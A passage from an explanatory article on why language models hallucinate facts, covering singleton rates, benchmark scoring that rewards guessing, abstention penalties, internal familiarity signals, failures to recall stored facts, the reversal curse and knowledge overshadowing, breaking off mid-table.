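Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models whose training data they controlled. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.) They built true statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated each statement a random number of times, using a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very frequent and most are rare. They then drew 10,000 statements to train a bigram model, a very simple language model that chooses each item based only on the one before it, and had it generate 10,000 new statements.

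The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when all were. This fits the theory's lower bound, the singleton rate minus miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. But the experiment doesn't closely test the proposed cause, because a bigram model can also get facts wrong that appear many times in its data. After the genre "drama", for example, it picks the year of any drama in the data. Since the sample size was fixed, data with fewer singletons also contained fewer distinct films for the model to mix up.

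The second experiment is closer to current practice. Miao and Kearns further trained four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Here too, models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less, and they also learned faster.

They also tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model. With the singleton rate at about 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training. For T5-small, the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Its error rate on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept falling slowly without the intervention. On the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination,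 while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

The 40% figure is also less useful to someone with a question than it sounds, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in text that the models generated freely. Repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it generates those more often and facts it has barely learned less often. It has not learned the rare facts any better, so a user who asks about one does not benefit. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model could become biased towards whatever its trainers chose to repeat.

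### Why guessing survives later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. This reduces hallucination, but chatbots still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and a closed-end investment fund, and none asked for context or declined to answer.

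Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to how tests award marks. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so abstaining can never be the better choice. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers out of ten, with 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations. Access to search doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

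Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. The share of questions it declined fell by about 62 percentage points and its accuracy rose by fewer than six, so its earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible.

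OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy score, so developers don't choose models by accuracy alone. The survey of tests shows that an incentive to guess exists, but nobody has shown how much hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

A test can make guessing unprofitable by taking points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, the penalty must be

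L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) An equivalent scheme deducts nothing for errors and gives t points for abstaining.

Several national examinations have already used penalties of this kind. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adapt to it, and to do this in established tests rather than in special hallucination tests that few developers report. The right threshold depends on the use. An engineer at Leith might set it at 0.9 because a wrong seal could leak hot liquid, while someone who is brainstorming might prefer a guess.

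In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with the original SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Same, with check | Penalty of 1, not stated | Same, with check | Penalty of 1, stated | Same, with check |
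|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Just stating the penalty helped all four models. It raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, which means the model could withhold doubtful answers when the penalty was stated. But without the check, all four models still scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a model that always abstained.

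Kalai and colleagues also report that with the scoring stated, the check no longer lowers accuracy when there is no penalty. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, at a penalty of zero, they replaced the check with a different procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated penalties well still needs a sensible default.

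### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a recall test from Artificial Analysis, reports accuracy and guessing separately. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer to 100% for one that never abstains, regardless of accuracy.

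The latest figures vary widely between models. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Missing facts alone cannot account for this range, because the measure leaves out every question the model got right. How a developer trains a model to handle doubt probably matters a great deal.

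The hallucination rate does not measure how often a model's answers are wrong, which is what a user who has just received an answer needs to know. In Sun and colleagues' older test, GPT-4's rate by this definition was 39% for well-known entities and 20% for obscure ones, even though its answers about the obscure ones were wrong more often. A very low rate can also result from excessive caution, because a model that declines a question it could have answered lowers both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

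### Familiar names and unfamiliar details

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at a time.

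Across all four entity types, some signals were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The clearest were in the middle layers. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, one signal responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the made-up "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues checked this with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" signals were more active for these songs.

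These signals affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model refused almost every question, and it also refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that signal from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, but led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1.

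Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When a language model recalls a fact, components called attention heads copy information from the entity's name to the place where the answer will appear. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made these heads attend less to the name, and strengthening the "known" signal made them attend more. The researchers had found the signals in the base model, before any training to refuse, so later training seems to have used an existing signal. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, in which the base model guesses and later training can restrain it. However, the model does not report the signal reliably. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still favoured "yes".

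Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of its paper "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a group of internal features that makes it respond that it has insufficient information is active unless suppressed. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature that suppresses this default, so the model answers. A question about the unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate that feature, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

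The same thing can happen without any intervention. Anthropic found that when Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the "known entity" feature may become active and switch off the default. The model then makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model now, and newer ones may work differently.

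This mechanism could explain why the models in the HalluHard test invented answers more often about real but obscure artworks than about fictitious ones. It would also be a particular problem for rare relations of well-known entities, because the signal depends on the entity's name rather than on the detail in question. George H. W. Bush's name, for example, would presumably activate the signal even in a model that had never learned where he studied.

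A useful indicator would have to respond to the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, by comparing the model's activity just before right and wrong answers. One signal, which is also active for phrases such as "the cause remains under investigation", was higher before wrong answers. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it would be higher before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too weak to be the only basis for deciding whether to answer, though it might help a system decide when to look something up. A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to recall a fact that its weights contain.

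## Facts that are stored but not recalled

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother was, and it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed, even though its first answer showed that it had the fact. Researchers therefore distinguish encoding, which is storing a fact in the weights, from recall, which is producing it when someone asks in a new way. A model needs an outside source for a fact it never stored, but it may only need a different question or more time to reason to recall one it did.

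### How repetition builds knowledge

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how repetition in training affects how much knowledge a model stores. They trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They measured the stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. A birth date in their data has 67,200 possible values, so it carries about 16 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birth date took up roughly 8 parameters. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, so a birth date took up roughly 16.

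They estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together, so lack of space alone is unlikely to explain why much larger models miss facts from Wikipedia. Junk in the training text also reduces how much useful knowledge models store. When models saw each fact 100 times, they stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge if seven-eighths of the training text was junk than if none was. Even with 1,000 exposures amid the junk, they stored 1.3 times less than models that saw each fact only 100 times without it. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

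In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed single facts through the training of OLMo, an open model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from saved copies and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each time a passage appeared, the model gave the correct completion a higher probability, but the gain faded over the following steps. Word-for-word repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster. The larger version gained more per appearance than the smaller one, while copies from late in training gained no more than earlier ones.

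If a fact appears again before the last gain has faded, the gains add up. Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold", an interval between appearances beyond which a model never learns the fact, however long it trains. This would explain the older view that models do not learn rare facts. They projected the threshold from passages that appeared at most ten times, and they expect it to differ between kinds of fact.

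Later work suggests that a model must also learn how to look facts up. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model of about 44 million parameters on invented biographies and tested it on sentences worded differently from those in training. The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its accuracy about individuals then stayed near zero for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it began to connect names with attributes. During this period, it was forming the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer belongs. A new model trained using attention patterns from one that had passed this stage did not go through the flat period.

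When some people appeared in the data more often than others, the flat period was shorter, but the model then learned more slowly about the rest. The model began to hallucinate, which here means making confident false statements about people it had never seen, at the same time as it began to correctly recall facts about people it had seen.

### Testing storage and recall separately

Those experiments used invented facts and mostly small models. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to see how much of Wikipedia they had stored and how much they could recall. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

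The encoding test recreates the setting in which the model probably read the fact. According to one article, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The model receives the article up to the word "bassist" and must either continue the text or answer a question about the bassist's name. The knowledge test omits the article and consists of four short questions. The answer to the two direct questions is Paterson, and the answer to the two reverse questions is the band. In each direction, one question is worded much like the article and the other is worded as an ordinary user might ask it.

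The model answers each question q eight times. Its grade is

g(q) = c/(c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out partial answers and refusals. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. The model encodes the fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows it if it passes all four of the others. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with thinking switched off, and knowledge both with and without it. Thinking here means intermediate reasoning that a model generates before its answer. The results sort facts into five profiles.

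| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 56.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 17.6% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
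| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, though the newer GPT-5.2 encoded only 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Even with thinking, 11–12% of the facts were encoded but not recalled.

Figures from Calderon and colleagues suggest that larger Gemma models recall a larger share of the facts they have encoded. The share recalled directly rises from about 6% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 24% with 4 billion, 37% with 12 billion and 47% with 27 billion. They nevertheless conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. Recall failures do make up a larger share of all facts in the bigger models, but mainly because those models have encoded more facts that they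 can fail to recall.

For the facts Calderon and colleagues tested, rarity mostly affected whether Gemini 3 Pro could recall a fact it had encoded. They sorted facts by the page views of their articles. The model encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, or about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. If the model encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the 60% would rise only to 63%. If it instead recalled encoded rare facts as well as popular ones, the figure would rise to 80%.

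### The reversal curse

The failure with Tom Cruise's mother is an example of what Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn to answer questions that start from B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model named the person 96.7% of the time when the question gave the description, as in the training text, but its accuracy was 0.1% when the question gave the name and asked for the description. For other statements, which gave the name first in training, the model was prompted with the description and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

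To test recall of real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the famous child. It succeeded for only 33% of these parents, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten tries as a success. GPT-4's later training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but base models from the Llama family, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

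*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reversal curse, a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it was trained on, remains even after training on trillions of tokens. The paper attributes this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may never appear in the less usual order. Adding reversed text to the training data, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversal questions. Models also have no trouble reversing a statement in the prompt, so the curse affects what a model learned in training and not evidence supplied with the question.

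Calderon and colleagues argue that recall is the problem behind Berglund and colleagues' random-name result, even though it looks like missing knowledge. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. When each question came with four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. This supports the recall explanation, because a model with no stored link between two entities should struggle to pick the right answer from plausible alternatives.

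That shows the models had stored the facts, but not necessarily in both directions. A multiple-choice question puts both names in the prompt. To find the band that Paterson helped to form, a model could go through the listed bands and check whether Paterson was the bassist of each, following the article's order from band to bassist. The model could then recognize the right answer using only the forward link, which would be consistent with Berglund and colleagues' result. Whether the facts are stored in one direction or both, a wrong answer to a reverse question is poor evidence that the fact is missing from the weights.

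### Why thinking helps with simple facts

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and under 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking helped most with facts the models had the most trouble recalling directly. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on encoded rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, while GPT-5 gained 19 on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, gave more varied answers but were less consistently right.

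This is surprising, because asking for a bassist's name requires no chain of deductions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause by testing three models whose thinking users can switch on or off, using SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simple questions from EntityQuestions. The researchers took up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Thinking raised this number for every model on both tests. The few multi-step questions in SimpleQA Verified did not benefit more than the simple ones.

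Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less, so switching to thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. But the filler never did as well as real reasoning, and on SimpleQA Verified more than about 2,000 tokens of it made the results worse.

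The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, without thinking it wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but with its own list of earlier kings in the prompt it correctly named Birendra. The list also makes counting easier, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of related facts on recall.

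Because the model generates these intermediate facts itself, some are false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably exists because hard questions cause errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They estimate that keeping only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. However, they checked the facts using a model with web search, and such a system could look up the answer directly.

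Training can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can make a model reliably give a correct answer that it used to give rarely, but only if that answer already appears occasionally. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that best helps recall, and that similar training can improve this. Models may still fail to recall some stored facts after such training. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model's internal signals showed that it knew an answer perfectly, yet it was very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated attempts.

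### How much of the gap is real

WikiProfile's scoring makes the gap between encoding and recall look larger than it would under equal rules, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions for encoding but all four for knowledge. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though every question was equally hard. The real questions are far from independent, since rewording them made no significant difference, but the scoring rule still matters. GPT-5 failed to know about 35% of its encoded facts under the full rule. The recall problem remains but is about half as large, at 17%, if passing the two direct questions is enough, as it would be for someone who needs the answer in one direction only.

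The encoding test might also count some guesses as stored facts. The text before the missing name is typically about 100 words long, and it can contain clues. For example, a paragraph about a Glasgow band formed in 1985 narrows down the possible bassists. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select facts that were hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma encoded only 14% of them, so the text alone does not usually reveal the answer. A stronger model could still guess better from the same text. Running the test on articles newer than a model's training data would show how often it guesses correctly.

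In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a much smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer, and let them finish it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. But someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To check for guessing, they took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely choices, and compared it with a wrong first token of the same type that the model had considered about equally probable. The four models tested this way continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This is good evidence of some stored knowledge, but the preference is modest, so guessing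 could account for much of the improvement on these questions.

The choice of Wikipedia limits the findings more than either problem does. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that even small models might have encoded, so they chose a source that developers probably favour in training. A "rare" fact in their test comes from the opening paragraph of a little-read article, whereas most small manufacturers have no article at all. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instead built closed-book questions from web text that developers usually filter out of training data. Such facts would be a harder test of encoding. A 95% encoding rate for Wikipedia therefore doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues' proposed threshold, since the rarest facts on the web may well fall below it.

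### Which missing relations a model might recall

Of the four kinds of underexplored relation, the recall account best fits facts about little-known entities that a widely used public source describes. It probably also covers rarely discussed relations of famous entities, if the training text stated them often enough, but WikiProfile measures the popularity of the article, not the relation. WikiProfile also does not test relations that hold only under a condition, because Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time and questions with more than one correct answer. Facts that were never in the training text, such as the entry in the Leith plant's maintenance log, are outside the account by definition. The account may not cover the name Ostrell Seals, which appears in a single catalogue. The singleton bound allows a model to memorise such a fact, but the studies of repetition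 suggest that it usually won't.

The plant could train a model further on its log, but this can make the model lose facts it has already learned. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies only partly prevented this. Putting the log entry in the prompt avoids the problem because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

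These results weaken the argument that rare public facts always have to come from outside the model. A strong model may already have stored the fact and be able to recall it by thinking, so a wrong answer given without thinking is not enough reason to add the relation to a graph. Outside evidence can still help, because a retrieved statement supplies the fact whether the model never stored it or failed to recall it, and the user can check the source. The two failures are also hard to tell apart in practice, because the encoding test requires the passage that originally stated the fact, which already contains the answer.

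## When a familiar association overrides the specific one

Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model may name Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. The model answers as if the word "singer" were missing. Unlike a recall failure, overshadowing always involves a competing fact. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and found that models trained only on true statements still combined them into false ones. In this section, hallucination means a confident false answer, except in the medical study below, which uses a wider definition.

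### How a condition drops out

The definition starts from two sets of training statements, m popular and n rare, that share most of their words, called X_share. A popular statement adds a distinguishing part x_a and has the answer Y_a, while a rare one adds x_b and has the answer Y_b. For the pump, the shared words might be "The seal material of the P40 pump at … is", with nitrile as Y_a, "Leith" as x_b and fluorocarbon as Y_b. A model that has never seen the plant's private log has no exception to overshadow, so suppose that a trade magazine had reported the Leith exception once and that 100 web pages had named nitrile for P40s at other sites.

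A model that uses the condition gives fluorocarbon a high probability when the question mentions Leith. Under overshadowing, its prediction falls back to what the common words alone suggest:

P(Y_b | X_share + x_b) → P(Y_a | X_share)

The model assigns nitrile the probability that should go to fluorocarbon, because nitrile is the most likely answer when "Leith" is removed from the question. Zhang and colleagues measure this effect with three quantities.

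- Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the number of popular statements for each rare one. In the magazine example it is 100.
- Relative length, L = (len(X_share) + len(x_b))/len(x_b), compares the whole question with its distinguishing part, in tokens. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, one of which is the condition, so L = 7.
- The relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR, divides the rate at which the model gives Y_a when the rare condition applies (HR) by the rate at which it correctly gives Y_a for the popular statements (RR). If a model answers "nitrile" to 45% of questions about Leith and 90% of questions about other plants, R is 0.5.

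Without the division, a model that had never learned the popular answer would seem resistant to overshadowing.

The law that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their experiments is

R = α log(P/P_c)

where α sets the slope and P_c is the ratio at which R would be zero. R follows the same form for relative length and for model size, with different constants. Because the law is logarithmic, moving from 10:1 to 100:1 adds as much to R as moving from 100:1 to 1,000:1 would if the law still held there. The first step takes 90 more popular statements for each rare one and the second takes 900, so much of the harm comes from fairly modest imbalances. The line cannot rise forever, since HR is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The experiments stopped at 100:1.

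### The experiments behind the law

Nobody can count every wording of a fact in ordinary web text, so Zhang and colleagues built statements from random tokens and trained models from scratch on them. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1, L from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each quantity.

They then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in plain English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. Other sets covered dates, negation, simple logic and altered proverbs. The lines fitted to random tokens predicted R on these tasks with an average relative error of 8%, which is 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

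The researchers changed P by adding popular statements, so each of these English sets contained exactly one rare statement. Yet R was higher at 100:1 than at 2:1. A fact can therefore become harder to get right when only the amount of text about its rival increases. This is the best evidence that overshadowing differs from plain rarity, which Kandpal and colleagues measured.

The tasks still differ greatly from real exceptions. Nothing about the sixth event explains why it is in Istanbul, so a model that always answers "Dubai" has learned the only pattern there is. An engineer could explain the Leith seal by pointing to the hotter liquid, and such reasons might help a model keep an exception separate from the usual case.

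To look for the effect in a model trained on real text, Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. Asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 affirmative mentions in the training text and 7,265 negative ones, only a modest imbalance. But they report just five such examples and no error rate, so these results don't test the law. In one example, the model was asked for female AI scientists and included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio in its answer. The count for the rarer side was zero, so a missing fact would explain that answer as well as overshadowing does.

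The paper also offers a theoretical explanation based on a bound on the model's error on the popular statements. The bound tightens as m and L grow, which makes it plausible that a popular pattern spreads to cases where it doesn't belong. But the law doesn't follow from the bound, because the bound doesn't directly cover the rare statements and its term containing m shrinks with the square root of m, not the logarithm.

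### Whether larger models overshadow more

The law's claim that R rises with model size is its least convincing part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common patterns. Yet larger models generally answer more questions about rare facts correctly. Both could be true, since R concerns only facts with a strong rival, but the experiments are weak evidence about size. The models came from several families that differ in more than size. Fine-tuning also used batches of 16 statements for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but one statement at a time for those with 6 or 7 billion.

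In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that the effect also depends on how long a model has been trained. They trained four models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token data and tested them after every pass through it. The overshadowing rate often climbed to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to zero. It rose and fell sooner in larger models, so a larger model can have a higher or lower rate than a smaller one depending on when training stops.

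Huang and colleagues argue that popular statements account for most of the total error at first, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned the popular statements, the rare ones make up a large share of the remaining error, and training starts to correct them. Larger datasets slowed the recovery. They infer that large commercial models, which train on trillions of varied tokens, never optimise enough for the rare statements. That may be right, but the largest dataset they tested had only 26 million tokens.

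Huang and colleagues also looked for the circuit responsible, meaning the small subset of a model's components and connections that matters for a particular answer. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the distinguishing part, scored each connection by how much that difference affected the model's preference for the rare answer, and discarded the low-scoring ones. Overshadowing was strong when the attention heads left in the circuit attended weakly to the distinguishing token, and it faded as heads that focused on that token appeared. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed information about the token to the next component, where the correct answer overtook the popular one. This matches the description of a condition dropping out, at least in small models.

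In a fine-tuned model with 410 million parameters, removing every connection outside the best-performing circuit also restored the correct answer on selected prompts. The method searches for a new circuit for each prompt, and Huang and colleagues give no overall success rate, so the result is more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a remedy.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* is the closest test of the size claim for recent models. It asks 32 models closed-book about 1,094 facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. Among answers from the Qwen3.5 family that gave at least one account and had no errors, the share giving both rose from 9% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 35% for the 397-billion-parameter one. If leaving out the second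 account is a form of overshadowing, larger models do less of it. The test is an imperfect match for overshadowing, because no condition in the question picks out the rarer account, and a model may omit a date that it treats as a mistake.

The same test supports the claim about popularity. The researchers counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of low-quality web pages. When the rarer account had one standard deviation more documents, the share of answers that gave both accounts was 15.1 percentage points higher. When the more common account had one standard deviation more, the share that gave only one was 14.2 points higher. These are associations, and the models' training text may differ from this collection. Answers that gave both accounts were rarest for consumer products and services, averaging 6.2% across the models, so a model may also fail to give both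 seal materials for one pump.

### Amplifying the ignored condition

If a model has learned the exception and the common answer is merely drowning it out, one can try to turn up the condition without any retraining. Zhang and colleagues do this with CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge). It masks the words of the question one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each word, to find the one that the model is neglecting. It then scores each plausible next token y by

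log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

where X is the full question and X′ the question with that word masked. A token counts as plausible if its probability is at least 1% of the top candidate's. Tokens that are plausible only with the full question get a similar score, with a substitute for the second term.

Suppose a model gives nitrile a probability of 0.60 and fluorocarbon 0.20 when the question mentions Leith, and 0.80 and 0.02 when it doesn't. Ordinary decoding picks nitrile. With natural logarithms, CoDA scores nitrile at log(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 and fluorocarbon at log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30, so it picks fluorocarbon. But if the model never learned about the exception, the word "Leith" gives CoDA no useful signal to amplify.

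The tests used two older models with 7 billion parameters each. MemoTrap includes requests to finish a well-known proverb with an unexpected word, such as "actions speak louder than thoughts". NQ-Swap supplies a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training and checks whether the answer follows the passage. The other two rows come from the researchers' own data. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one.

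| Test | Llama 2 7B | Same, with CoDA | Mistral 7B | Same, with CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
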